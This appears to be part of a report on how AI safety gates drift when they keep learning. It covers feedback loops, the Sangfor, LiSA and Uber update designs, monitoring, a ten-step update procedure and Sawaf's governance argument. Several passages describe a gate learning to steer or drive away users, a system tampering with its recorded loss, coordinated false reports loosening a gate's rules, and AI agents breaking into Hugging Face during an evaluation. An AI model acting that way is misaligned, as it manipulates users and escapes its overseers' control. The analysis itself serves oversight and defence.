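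*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) analyses medical risk scores that influence treatment and that developers later refit to the results. Successive scores may converge on a point where they predict their own effect, or swing between two values. Performance can get worse even while the methods for fitting the model improve. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a real case in which patients with asthma had a lower predicted risk from pneumonia because they had received more aggressive care. Using that prediction to treat them less aggressively would have put them in danger. Similarly, a gate that keeps people from getting help with poisons would record very little harm from questions about poisons, and might learn that those questions are safe.

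Changing the traffic isn't bad in itself. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision alarm, whose warnings turn out false when drivers heed them and brake in time. A gate that discourages attackers has worked, provided that it doesn't then learn from the drop in attacks to behave as if there had never been any attackers.

Even when retraining settles, it can settle on a bad model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, compare a stable model to a person in an echo chamber, whose opinions hold up only among people who share them. They construct a case in which the only stable model is also the worst one. With particular numbers, the model is a single number θ, every data point z equals 0.75θ, and the loss is

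ℓ(z; θ) = −θz + θ²/2

Each round of retraining finds the best model for the latest data, which multiplies θ by 0.75 and so shrinks it towards 0. But the loss in actual use is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0, so each round makes the result worse. Starting from θ = 2, the loss rises from −1 to −0.56 after one round and −0.32 after two.

Miller and colleagues chose this example to show what is possible, not what is typical. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together if deploying a model changes the data little enough. Retraining is therefore less risky for an operator whose gate barely affects who uses the service than for one whose refusals drive whole professions away.

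A gate that keeps notes instead of changing its weights can drift too. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of agents that update their own memory, skills or weights, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that a harmless record can become unsafe when a system reuses it outside the conditions in which it was valid. For example, a reviewer might approve a hospital's question about lethal doses, and the gate might note that such questions are acceptable. It would be a mistake to apply that note to an anonymous account. Chen and colleagues also suggest that a system could drift from within if it repeatedly keeps whichever updates worked locally, though they present this as a possible mechanism, not an observed one.

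People can also deliberately corrupt the feedback to move a learning gate towards the policy they want instead of the one its operator approved.

### Rewarding a gate for what happens next

The last mechanism can teach a gate to steer its users. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a machine that learns to predict anything. Its makers ask only that it be accurate. An intern worries that predicting a rise in stocks would cause one. Several predictions could then come true, and the machine would have to choose between them. A mathematician objects that training only moves the machine's answers towards what it should have said about past events. Reinforcement learning would be different, because it looks for whatever earns the most reward. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, in which traders can profit by causing the surprising events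 they bet on. Demski doesn't endorse any one character's view.

He develops the mathematician's point in *Partial Agency*, an essay he labels as very rough intuitions. It concerns supervised learning, which trains a model on examples with known answers. Suppose a gate wrongly blocks a chemist today, which adds 0.1 to its loss. She then leaves, which makes tomorrow's traffic easier and lowers the loss by 0.5. Supervised learning penalises whatever in the network caused today's mistake and credits tomorrow's improvement to whatever produced tomorrow's verdicts, so it doesn't reinforce driving the chemist away. Reinforcement learning can trace the 0.5 back to today's decision, which then appears to reduce the loss by 0.4 overall.

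Demski accepts that manipulation could survive supervised learning by accident, if the same part of the network both drove the chemist away and benefited from the easier traffic. He thinks this would be fragile, since other parts of the network could share the benefit without incurring the penalty for driving the chemist away. In the comments, Wei Dai worries that a capable enough system might instead develop the goal of lowering the recorded loss itself and tamper with the computer that stores it. Another commenter replies that training is more likely to produce simpler goals that don't require a detailed model of that computer.

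A gate that learns in use doesn't clearly belong to either category. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argues that ordinary machine learning gives a system no special awareness of itself, so it would not naturally look for self-fulfilling predictions. Lukas Finnveden replies in the comments that this depends on the data. Predictions can't affect training examples that are fixed in advance, but if the system makes predictions about the real world and its developers score it on what happens next, training may favour versions that find self-fulfilling predictions. John_Maxwell agrees that this sounds more like reinforcement learning, and Finnveden adds that developers could do it while believing they were doing supervised learning.

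### Experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues tested when learners exploit this kind of opportunity. In their first test, a model predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for the current step is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict at the next step, so the model can reduce its later error by accepting a larger one now. Models trained by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each error, almost never did this.

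The researchers then added an outer loop, population-based training, which trains many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the models learned to sacrifice accuracy to make the next number easier to predict. The measure of success was the same, but the outer loop could select models that were benefiting from what they had done earlier. Larger populations and more frequent selection made the problem worse.

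A second test used reinforcement learning in a game where cooperating loses half a point now and gains one point at the next step. The researchers set the learners to value only the immediate reward, so they should have stopped cooperating. With the outer loop, many cooperated anyway. Even without an outer loop, one common method, Q-learning, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its previous action, so it tended to cooperate just as the reward for earlier cooperation arrived, and it credited that reward to the current move. Setting a learner to value only immediate reward therefore doesn't always prevent behavior that raises later rewards.

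The third experiment simulated a news service in which seeing an article increases a reader's interest in similar ones, and readers who dislike what they are shown tend to leave. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, but its readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster too. The extra change appeared only among recommenders more than 60% accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones were not capable of causing it.

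Krueger and colleagues also tried to prevent manipulation by repeatedly moving each learner between copies of the environment, so that another learner would benefit from what it did. This worked well in the two small tests but not in the news simulation. The results show that adding a selection step can change what a system learns, even if each model inside it trains in the ordinary way. They don't show how often a real gate would find an opportunity to manipulate, because the researchers built that opportunity into all three toy environments.

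An operator can create such an outer loop without writing new training code. Suppose a company runs ten versions of a gate for a month and keeps the one with the fewest appeals per thousand users. That version might make fewer mistakes, or its refusals might be so discouraging that people leave without appealing. The appeal rate doesn't distinguish these cases, which is why Bengio's consequence invariance forbids choosing a version by its effects in deployment.

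### Why anticipating the effects can make things worse

To avoid bad stable points, Miller and colleagues propose that the learner anticipate how its predictions will change the data, instead of simply retraining. This makes sense for many forecasting problems, but it would reward a gate for changing the data in its own favour.

A coin example from Perdomo and colleagues illustrates the danger. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. Repeated retraining settles on a forecast of 75%, and the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. A learner that takes its own influence into account reduces the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183 by forecasting about 83%. That forecast is wrong, since the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time, but the error falls because the outcome has become more predictable.

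*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) similarly finds that learners that account for their own influence when they optimise can have larger side effects than learners that ignore it. If a gate settles at a bad stable point, the safer response is for people to notice and change the policy or the data.

### Losing accuracy and acquiring goals

A gate that appeals have made too lenient is inaccurate, but leniency isn't its goal, and it will improve if its operator gives it better labels. A gate that has learned to drive away difficult users has something closer to a goal under the causal definition of agency, because it would behave differently if its verdicts stopped driving them away. Better labels on individual exchanges might not correct this gate if its operator still rewarded it for the later results.

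| Mechanism | What is enough to cause it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided feedback | Retraining on whatever labels arrive | Too lenient, or blind to harms it never flags |
| Traffic shaped by the gate | Retraining on recent traffic | Settles on a bad policy or swings between two |
| Corrupted feedback | Retraining on signals that outsiders can send | Follows whoever sends them |
| Reward for consequences | Optimising over later outcomes, including choosing versions by their results | May learn to steer users |

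A system can make its own predictions come true without having a goal. Vanessa Kosoy gives an example in the comments on John_Maxwell's post. If a system predicts A, then A happens 99% of the time and B happens 1% of the time. If it predicts B, then B always happens. The system doesn't model its own influence. It only estimates how often A occurs and predicts A that often. Since A always happens slightly less often than the system predicts it, the estimate keeps falling until the system predicts only B. By then B always happens, and the system would have caused this whether it helped or hurt its score.

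The weekly test on a fixed set of past requests should catch a gate that has become lenient about similar requests. It may miss a gate that steers its users, because such a gate could judge every old request correctly and still phrase its refusals to discourage complaints. To detect steering, the operator would have to compare what happens to users after verdicts from different versions of the gate, without using the comparison to reward the gate.

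Developers also retrain a locked gate when they update it, so locking alone doesn't prevent the first three mechanisms. If they build each new release from the old gate's logs, they can reproduce the same errors more slowly. But people get a chance to find those errors before the release goes live.

### Wrappers and reviewers that learn

Some people hope that a small learning component could control a much more capable model. The forum post *Aligned AI as a wrapper around an LLM* proposes training a language model only to predict text and surrounding it with a smaller AI trained to act well. This wrapper would handle all contact with the world and decide when to consult the model. The author hopes the wrapper's intelligence would stay "stunted" because it could leave the hard thinking to the model, but admits to not knowing how to train the wrapper.

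One commenter replies that the wrapper would eventually have to judge actions too subtle for people to assess. Either it would fail, or its developers would have to make it superhuman, and then the wrapper itself would need controlling. The author answers that staying in control for one more step may be enough, until AI slightly better than the best human researchers can work on the next. The commenter still thinks the wrapper could be useful for delaying the problem. The objection is stronger for a wrapper that learns from results, since it could acquire both the ability and the goals that the design was meant to keep out.

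Another forum exchange concerns an agent with an internal reviewer that blocks any planned action whose predicted harm is too high. The agent's designer says the reviewer only blocks actions and never feeds into training. He or she hopes nobody will add reinforcement learning during deployment, because that would bring back the danger of optimising a goal that people haven't carefully defined. The other participant expects developers to add it anyway, because it would make agents more capable. As an alternative, they discuss freezing the agent before deployment and only then attaching the reviewer, so that its verdicts never shape the agent.

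Even if a gate never changes, an agent that keeps learning can learn which actions get through if the gate's objections are part of what it learns from. Futurium makes the same argument about company agents and adds that the agent can also learn from the adjustments people make after each flag.

### The risk of refusing to learn

Input drift can make a locked gate much less effective within weeks. Suppose a gate catches 90% of familiar attacks but only 10% of a new kind. The new kind makes up 1% of attacks in its first week, and its share doubles every week. By the seventh week it makes up 64% of attacks, and the gate catches only about 39% of all attacks (0.36 × 90% + 0.64 × 10%). Nobody approved letting most attacks through, just as nobody would have approved the policy of a gate that had drifted.

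*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) points out that a deployed safety classifier applies the policy it was trained on, which may never have matched the operator's own, and that its verdicts get worse as usage changes and attackers adapt. *DriftGuard* (2026) warns that harm can change within a small part of the traffic while the overall statistics look much the same. It also reports that targeted updates caught more toxic text than no updates.

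The protected model can change as well. A gate that reads a model's internal activity fits only that model, and *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) examines what happens when developers update the model but keep the old gate. The gate can then be wrong with high confidence, even without an attacker or new slang, and an operator who looks only at its confidence may not notice. One commenter on the Futurium piece argues more broadly that any certificate is partly out of date as soon as it is issued, because developers keep retraining and patching models.

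Locking a gate limits one kind of risk but means accepting another. The main advantage is that a locked gate keeps handling familiar requests as it did when people approved it, and anyone can reproduce its mistakes. A gate that keeps learning can lose abilities it already had. For example, many appeals about chemistry questions can make it more lenient about nerve agents.

A learning gate may also be slow to get better at catching new attacks, the ability that justifies the risk. To learn about a new jailbreak from its traffic, it needs some sign that the jailbreak worked, and attackers don't usually report their successes. In the illustrative week above, the gate would receive hundreds of complaints about its refusals and probably none about the harm it missed. Learning from user feedback is therefore better suited to reducing false positives than to catching new attacks, which someone usually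 has to search for.

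## Updating a gate without losing control of it

An operator who finds a new attack still has to update the gate to catch it. The four main ways to do this differ in who approves the change and how completely the operator can reverse it.

| Way of updating | What changes | Who approves it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the policy text | A few sentences that the guard model reads | The policy's owner, or nobody if there is no review | Restore the old text |
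| Adding remembered cases | Notes or rules that the gate looks up for similar requests | A reviewer for each case, or nobody | Delete the note and everything derived from it |
| Retraining at intervals | The gate's weights | People who compare the versions before release | Put the old version back |
| Continuous adaptation | Weights, notes or thresholds, during use | Nobody | Return to a saved copy and lose every later change, good or bad |

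An operator who kept a copy of the old text or weights can restore them in minutes. Remembered cases are harder to remove. If a gate has condensed a dozen notes into a general rule, deleting one mistaken note leaves the rule in place. In their survey of self-updating agents, Chen and colleagues found plenty of research on keeping bad entries out or blocking their use, but little on repairing what a system has already derived from a bad entry or on retesting the system once it resumes learning.

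### Damage from further training

Retraining a gate can change its verdicts on prompts unrelated to the new examples. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) trained three guard models on 2,000 harmless, general-purpose instructions to imitate a company adapting a guard to its own field. Granite Guardian refused 17 of 20 harmful prompts before this training and none afterwards, when all its answers were unusable. WildGuard's refusals fell from seven to one, while Llama Guard's rose from one to three.

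This small test is a poor measure of how well the guards work. It counted refusals by searching for keywords, but a guard model normally returns a label. Even before the extra training, 90% of Llama Guard's answers fitted none of the test's categories. After that training, Granite Guardian's internal activity no longer distinguished harmful from harmless prompts at all, which suggests that the training broke the model, a failure an operator would notice at once.

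WildGuard's less obvious decline is more worrying. On four larger benchmarks, the success rate of attacks against it rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. For malware and hacking the rate rose from 10% to 40%, while for fraud it fell from 10% to zero. Repeating the training with a penalty for disturbing the internal patterns that separate harmful from harmless prompts brought the overall rate down to 3.6%, below the original. But the rate for attacks involving physical harm rose from zero to 10%. That is probably one success in ten prompts, so it may be chance, but an operator who checked only the average wouldn't know to investigate.

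General-purpose models have the same weakness. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which innocuous training data weakened a model's safeguards. One study found that examples containing lists or mathematics tended to weaken them the most.

A rise in accuracy can also hide a loss of reliability. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) compared successive versions of ordinary text classifiers, not gates. In one case, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%. The study then inserted extra spaces, which shouldn't change the answer, into the 7,513 examples that both versions had classified correctly. The old version gave the same answer 69% of the time, and the new one only 45%.

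Retraining can also work as intended. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compared four successive versions of Llama Guard on risks relevant to Instagram and found that later versions covered more of them.

### Sangfor: a new gate within a day

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, retrains its gate each time its staff confirm a new kind of failure. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has been the company's main way of updating the gate since April 2026.

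Staff collect new jailbreaks from customers, internal tests, research papers and forums. Software also searches the traffic for groups of at least 30 conversations that are unlike anything in the training data, and staff decide whether each group represents a new harm. Once they confirm a failure, they give language models at least 30 examples of it, and the models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. If the failure is a new disguise, such as rewriting requests in classical Chinese, the models apply it to harmless requests too, so that the gate doesn't learn to block classical Chinese. If it is a new subject, such as help with gambling, the harmless half consists of closely related requests, such as those for advice on giving up gambling.

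The current gate then judges each example eight times. The system keeps every example that the gate gets wrong or is unsure about, along with some of the easy ones, and trains a new gate from the original base model on everything it has kept since the first round. A fixed rule based on F1 scores decides what happens next:

- If the new gate scores below 90 on the new threat, the models write new examples.
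- If it scores at least 95, and its score on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than 5 points, it goes into service.
- In all other cases it gets a second stage of training, which penalises missed harms more than false positives.

After two failed attempts, a person takes over.

A round takes 16 to 24 hours, down from 40 to 90 for the manual process, and includes about two hours of staff time. From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, in which the models that write the examples are also weak. Ming and colleagues report six of the rounds in detail. For misinformation about territorial sovereignty, the F1 score rose from 22 to 99 and stayed there through four later rounds. Scores on six general benchmarks stayed about level or rose.

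The release rule is flawed because it compares each version only with the previous one. A gate could lose just under 5 points on the same old threat in every round, pass each time, and fall from 97 to about 67 after six rounds. No such decline happened in the reported rounds, although the score on one general benchmark fell by 4 points in the gambling round before mostly recovering. Also comparing every candidate with the best earlier score would prevent such a decline.

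The system also looks only for harm that the gate missed. Blocking too much never triggers a round, so the gate could become steadily stricter over many rounds. The harmless near-misses in each batch help counter this, but only for the subject of that round.

It isn't clear whether this counts as a locked gate. Ming and colleagues write that people act only to confirm a failure or to take over after repeated failures, but also mention a release review without describing it. If new versions are released on the F1 rule alone, nobody approves them, and Sangfor has a learning gate that changes in large steps.

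### LiSA: a fixed gate with a growing rulebook

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) keeps the gate's weights unchanged and gives the gate rules drawn from users' reports. It is for questions whose answers depend on local custom, such as what one colleague may tell another about a client. At the end of each day, a larger model turns the reported mistakes into general rules, for example that sharing public information is acceptable even for people in confidential jobs. Where similar cases have different correct verdicts, the system adds narrower local rules. The next day, it retrieves the rules closest to each request and includes them in the gate's input.

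A general rule comes into use only after it has enough evidence. If s reports support it and c contradict it, its confidence is

confidence = the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution

and it needs a confidence of at least 0.55. With no contradictions, the formula simplifies to 0.05 raised to the power 1/(s + 1). One supporting report gives 0.22, four give 0.549 and five give 0.61, so the rule comes into use after the fifth. With one contradiction it needs about seven supporting reports.

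Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on three benchmarks covering privacy and harmful requests to agents. They simulated five to ten days of use, with 50 or 60 requests a day. The unaided gate had an average F1 score of 0.818, and LiSA raised it to 0.962. When they reversed 20% of the reported labels at random, LiSA still scored 0.917. Without the confidence requirement, it scored 0.854.

Errors in real reports are unlikely to be random. A group of users who want a more lenient gate would all send the same false correction, and LiSA's way of counting evidence would help them succeed. When it creates a new rule, it counts every report from that day whose corrected verdict matches the rule's as evidence for the rule, whatever the report was about. Five reports that the gate was too strict, and none that it was too lenient, could therefore bring a new permissive rule into use the next morning. Local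 rules have no confidence requirement. The gate reads them along with the number of reports on each side, and one false report alongside a correct one is enough to create one.

The simulation also left out one-sided feedback, because the gate received a report for each of its mistakes, missed harms included.

LiSA's rules are in plain language, so an operator can read and delete them. But the system rebuilds its rulebook every day from all the reports it has received, so a deleted rule may return unless the operator also removes the reports behind it. LiSA is a learning gate because no person approves the rules before they take effect. An operator could turn it into a locked gate by having someone approve each day's new rules.

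### Uber: signals that can't change the policy

Uber's gate checks whether a request belongs to the job of the agent receiving it. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that reads lists of what each agent may and may not handle. The same model serves every agent, and an update normally changes only the lists.

Unusual traffic, new attacks and confirmed mistakes can start an investigation, but they never change the policy in use. Before anyone drafts a change, Uber separates the examples used to draft it from those used to test it, and keeps variants of one attack in the same set. It also limits how many examples can come from one source, so that a single customer or attacker can't dominate. A stronger model labels real traffic without access to the gate's verdict. Reviewers then check the cases where the label and the verdict differ and a sample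 of those where they match.

A separate program groups the gate's mistakes and proposes a new draft of the lists. The program can't alter the labels, approve its own proposal or change the policy in use. The draft must pass three sets of held-out tests, covering clear-cut cases, attacks and recent traffic. It then runs in shadow mode and on a limited share of traffic, and a person who didn't write it must approve it before it takes effect. If something goes wrong, Uber restores the previous lists without changing the guard model.

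On the researchers' own benchmark, the guard was right 85.7% of the time with only a general description of each agent. A list of permitted requests raised this to 93.2%, and one revision based on the guard's mistakes raised it to 95.9%. False positives stayed at about 3.7%. The researchers then added a list of forbidden requests. An operator who tested only for missed harm would have considered this an improvement, because the guard caught slightly more of what it should block, but false positives rose to 8.2% and accuracy fell to 94.9%.

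Pal and colleagues report that in production the gate wrongly blocks less than 1% and wrongly allows less than 2%. These are single figures, so they don't show whether the gate improved or worsened over successive updates. The evaluation also covers only direct attacks by users, not conversations that turn harmful over several messages or instructions planted in documents.

### Which kinds of drift each design prevents

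| Cause of drift | Sangfor | LiSA | Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided feedback | Partly: each batch is balanced, but only missed harms start a round | No | Mostly, through independent labels and checks on agreements |
| Traffic shaped by the gate | Mostly: it trains on examples written for the purpose | No: it learns only from requests it receives | Partly: two of the three test sets don't depend on recent traffic |
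| Corrupted feedback | Mostly: staff confirm each failure | Random errors, but not coordinated ones | Mostly, through limits on each source and human approval |
| Reward for consequences | Yes: labelled tests choose the version | Yes: it learns from corrected verdicts, not later outcomes | Yes, if Uber measures usefulness on labelled cases |

Only Sangfor's results follow a real gate through several updates. They cover about two months, which is long enough to reveal sudden forgetting but not slow drift. A gate that lost half a point per round would have lost 3 points after six rounds, less than the 4 points one benchmark score fell in a single round. LiSA's simulated users never left or changed their behaviour in response to the gate, so its experiment couldn't have produced drift caused by changing traffic, however long it ran.

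### Tracking a gate over months

Outsiders can look for drift by repeatedly sending a deployed system the same texts. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) did this in the summer of 2025 with 3,121 Wikipedia articles. The study asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat each article, and submitted the articles to OpenAI's separate moderation service.

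The moderation service, the only separate gate in the study, stayed the same between announced updates, but the models' own refusals changed without notice. Between August 18 and September 1, GPT-4.1's refusals on one topic about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5 went from refusing no abortion articles to refusing 20% of them (only two articles). Dai and colleagues note that a Texas bill on abortion medication was in the news that week, but they have no evidence that it caused the change.

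A single query is a weak test because a model's answers vary. GPT-4.1 had not previously refused one abortion article, but when the researchers sent it the article another 100 times, it refused 75 times. A check that queries the model only once would miss such a refusal a quarter of the time.

A gate can also be consistently wrong. The unchanging moderation service flagged a biography of Joe Biden's family as violent because it described the car accident that killed his first wife and daughter.

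Older gates have also changed while people were using them. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a 2023 study of Perspective API, a widely used service that scores how toxic a text is. The scores changed enough between evaluation periods to alter which language models ranked as least toxic. Anyone comparing scores from different periods would have mistaken a change in the gate for a change in the models.

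How quickly an auditor notices drift depends on how often they test. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) simulated audits of content moderation over 12 rounds. A schedule with random audits found drift after 1.3 rounds on average, regular audits after 2.0 and a single audit after 5.0. When the auditor used a stricter statistical test to limit false alarms from repeated checks, the average delay rose from 2.7 rounds to 4.2. An operator who tests a gate weekly faces the same tradeoff.

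Operators can also monitor the guard model's internal activity. *Regime-Conditional Verification* adds small probes that use this activity to estimate how likely each verdict is to break the operator's policy. The probes correct likely mistakes and raise an alarm if mistakes become more common. In a simulation that gradually introduced ten kinds of harm the probes had not been trained on, the alarm detected all ten, typically when the new material made up 11.5% of traffic. A real attack might never come close to that share, so the alarm suits broad changes in use better than rare, serious threats. Retraining the probes after an alarm, without changing the guard model, restored the earlier performance in 79 of 100 trials within a fixed labelling budget.

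### A procedure for updates

These systems and their weaknesses suggest a procedure with ten steps:

1. Collect appeals, reports of harm, red-team findings and a random sample of passed traffic. Limit how many cases come from any one customer or campaign.
2. Have people who know the policy label the cases without seeing the gate's verdicts.
3. Set some of the cases aside for testing before anyone studies them. Keep all variants of one attack on the same side of the split.
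4. Draft the change on a copy of the gate, and write down what it should and shouldn't affect.
5. Test the copy on new and old cases, category by category and language by language. Compare it with the current version and with the best earlier result.
6. Run it in shadow deployment and have people read a sample of the verdicts that would change.
7. Ask someone who didn't write the change to approve the exact combination of weights, policy text, remembered cases and threshold.
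8. Release it to 1% of traffic, then 10%, then everyone, with enough time between stages for problems to appear.
9. Watch flags, appeals and the weekly results on the fixed test set, and keep sampling passed traffic.
10. Return to the old version if a limit set before the release is crossed. Keep labels and notes produced by the faulty version out of the next update until someone has checked them.

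The full procedure may take a week, which is too long if somebody has just published a jailbreak for a dangerous subject. The operator can prepare an emergency procedure for this in advance. One person drafts a narrow rule that can only block, a second approves it within the hour, and it expires after three days unless it passes the full procedure. If the rule is wrong, some users get needless refusals for three days. A change that allows more could let through serious harm, so it should always go through the full procedure.

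### An update that fails an old category

Suppose an online marketplace wants its gate to catch rental scams, in which a fake landlord asks for a deposit on a flat that doesn't exist. The team retrains the gate and tests it on 1,200 harmful messages:

| Category (200 messages each) | Caught by the old gate | Caught by the new gate |
|---|---|---|
| Rental scams (new) | 60 | 188 |
| Spam | 188 | 194 |
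| Weapons sales | 190 | 192 |
| Encouraging self-harm | 186 | 188 |
| Threats | 184 | 190 |
| Account theft | 190 | 164 |
| Total | 998 | 1,116 |

The new gate catches 94% of rental scams, up from 30%, and its overall catch rate rises from 83% to 93%. It also does slightly better in four of the old categories. But it catches only 82% of attempts at account theft, down from 95%.

The team compares the two versions message by message. The new gate misses 30 account-theft messages that the old one caught and catches four that the old one missed, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Most of the 30 ask for bank details or a copy of a passport. The harmless half of the new training data came from real landlords, who often ask tenants for the same things, so the gate has learned to treat such requests as normal.

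Lowering the threshold would catch some of the thieves again, but it would also block genuine landlords. Instead, the team adds training examples in which thieves pose as landlords, and retrains from the same starting point as before. It needs new account-theft messages for the next test because it used the 30 failures to design the correction. Meanwhile, the old gate stays in service, with a temporary rule against the most common rental scam.

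If the team had tested only rental scams, or looked only at the total, it would have released the faulty version. The team might not have learned of the problem from user reports for weeks, since people whose accounts are stolen don't always know which message led to the theft.

### What the law says about systems that keep learning

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which applies only to high-risk systems, includes rules for systems that keep learning after they go on sale or into use. Their providers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take measures against any such feedback loops. A gate would create such a loop if it blocked chemists, lost them as users and then retrained on the remaining traffic.

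Under Article 43, a high-risk system that has been substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. For a system that keeps learning, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation at the first assessment. A provider could, for example, describe monthly retraining on a defined kind of data, with limits on how far performance may fall in each category. A general promise that the gate will improve with use would probably be too vague.

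The 2024 Act's rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, education, credit scoring and policing, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The rules for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, such as medical devices and lifts, were due to apply from August 2, 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

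A gate on a general chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, so neither article would apply to it. A gate built into a hiring tool would be part of a high-risk system, and updating the gate could count as modifying that system. A gate that keeps an agent from cutting off a city's electricity might be high-risk in its own right, because Annex III includes safety components of critical infrastructure.

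In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices. In 2022, Congress authorized it to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. According to the FDA's final guidance of December 2024 on devices that use AI, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each one, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. The guidance allows for both automatic and manual updates.

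These plans apply only to products that the FDA regulates as medical devices. The manufacturer of a diagnostic assistant that counts as a device could use its plan to cover updates to the assistant's built-in gate. If a hospital put its own gate in front of a general chatbot used for writing letters, the FDA's rules would not normally apply.

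## Who writes the gate's rules and who can check them

A careful update procedure keeps a gate close to its policy, but somebody still has to write the policy. At present that is usually the model's developer. It could instead be the business that builds a product on the model, the user, an independent body or the state. Each has different access to the system and different reasons to make the gate strict or loose:

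| Holder | Access | Gains from a strict gate | Gains from a loose gate | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | All traffic and the model's internal activity | Fewer scandals and lawsuits | Fewer customers lost to rivals | Its own staff, courts, regulators, and customers who can leave |
| Deploying business | Its own traffic and customer records | Less liability in its own field | More sales, fewer complaints | Its customers, its regulator, and the developer, which can cut it off |
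| User | Their own conversations | Protection from unwanted content | Fewer interruptions, or help with causing harm | Nobody, unless another gate also applies |
| Independent body | Whatever a law or contract provides | Less blame for missed harm | Little, unless developers fund it | Courts and its own board |
| State | Whatever it can compel | Public safety, or control over critics | Faster growth of its AI industry | Courts, voters and the press, where they are free |

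The developer has the best access but is hard for outsiders to correct. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) points out that the same firm trains the model, owns the infrastructure and can rewrite the terms of access on its own. Users also can't take their history with a model to a rival, so they lose it if they leave in protest.

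A deploying business often knows more about the people using a model than the model's developer does. The Center for American Progress notes that a developer may have no contact with the end users of a wellness app built on its model. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets a business set the harm categories and the threshold separately for each request. For example, a bank can focus on data leaks, and a fiction site can turn off the politics filter.

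Singapore's government offers its own gate, *LionGuard 2* (2025), to developers who need local safeguards. In a demonstration, it flagged unsafe content in local slang that OpenAI's moderation service had missed. A state may well understand its own languages better than a foreign company does, but it could also write rules that treat criticism of ministers as harmful.

### Sawaf's case against self-governance

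In *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, Sawaf (2026) argues that an AI provider cannot govern itself, however good its safety work is. He says governing requires one party to judge another. A football team that officiates at its own match isn't refereeing at all, even badly.

He also argues that if a system that evaluates itself drifts, its evaluation will drift too. Self-evaluation can be reliable only if the evaluator is trivially independent, like a thermostat measuring a room, or if its failures are independent of the system's. Even if an internal check were flawless, outsiders would have only the provider's word for it. He doesn't think regulation solves this, because regulators depend on what providers report.

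Sawaf therefore proposes a judgement layer between the model and its user interface. Every prompt, answer and action would pass through this layer before taking effect. States would write its rules, and its decisions would be open to inspection. The model's provider would not be allowed to build, host or maintain it. The proposal is untested, and Sawaf leaves the technical design to a later paper.

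The refereeing comparison works for verdicts that other people have to rely on, such as whether a model is safe enough to release, but it is less useful for judging whether a gate works. A coach who trains players not to foul prevents fouls without being a referee. Sawaf accepts that internal safety work is valuable and only denies that it is governance, so the dispute is partly about terminology.

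Sawaf's argument about shared failures applies strongly to Claude's self-assessment, because the model that read a persuasive prompt also judges the conversation. It applies less to a separate classifier, which makes partly different mistakes even if the same company trained it. But the company's managers still decide what the classifier should block, and better engineering can't correct that kind of decision. Sawaf cites, only as an illustration, a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI went ahead with a plan to allow adult content after its safety staff raised the alarm.

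Sawaf also appeals to the history of auditing, banking and medicine, in which societies learned to put the judge outside the organisation being judged. These precedents support a more modest arrangement than his layer. Drug companies run their own clinical trials and banks calculate their own capital, while outsiders set the rules and check the work. An auditor doesn't approve each payment before it leaves the bank. The closest equivalent for AI would be a developer that runs its own gate and an inspector with the legal power to examine it. Sawaf replies that AI acts too fast for occasional inspection. That is a reason to want continuous oversight, but the precedents don't show it would work.

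### Who would run the layer

Sawaf leaves this question open, along with how the operator would get its authority and how countries would coordinate. He considers these matters secondary, but they largely determine whether the layer would be an improvement. If each state ran the layer for its own residents, the state could read everything they asked an AI model. In a country that jails dissidents, that would be far worse than leaving the gate with the developer. An independent body might be safer, but it would need enough money to process a large service's traffic without delay, from a source other than the companies it judged.

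The layer would also miss some of the most serious cases, so it seems to fail Sawaf's own test. He requires a governance system to handle everything from harm to a single user to unauthorised action by autonomous agents, and he counts partial coverage as failure. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation, so a layer between the model and its users would not have intercepted them. Sawaf also excludes models that people run on their own computers.

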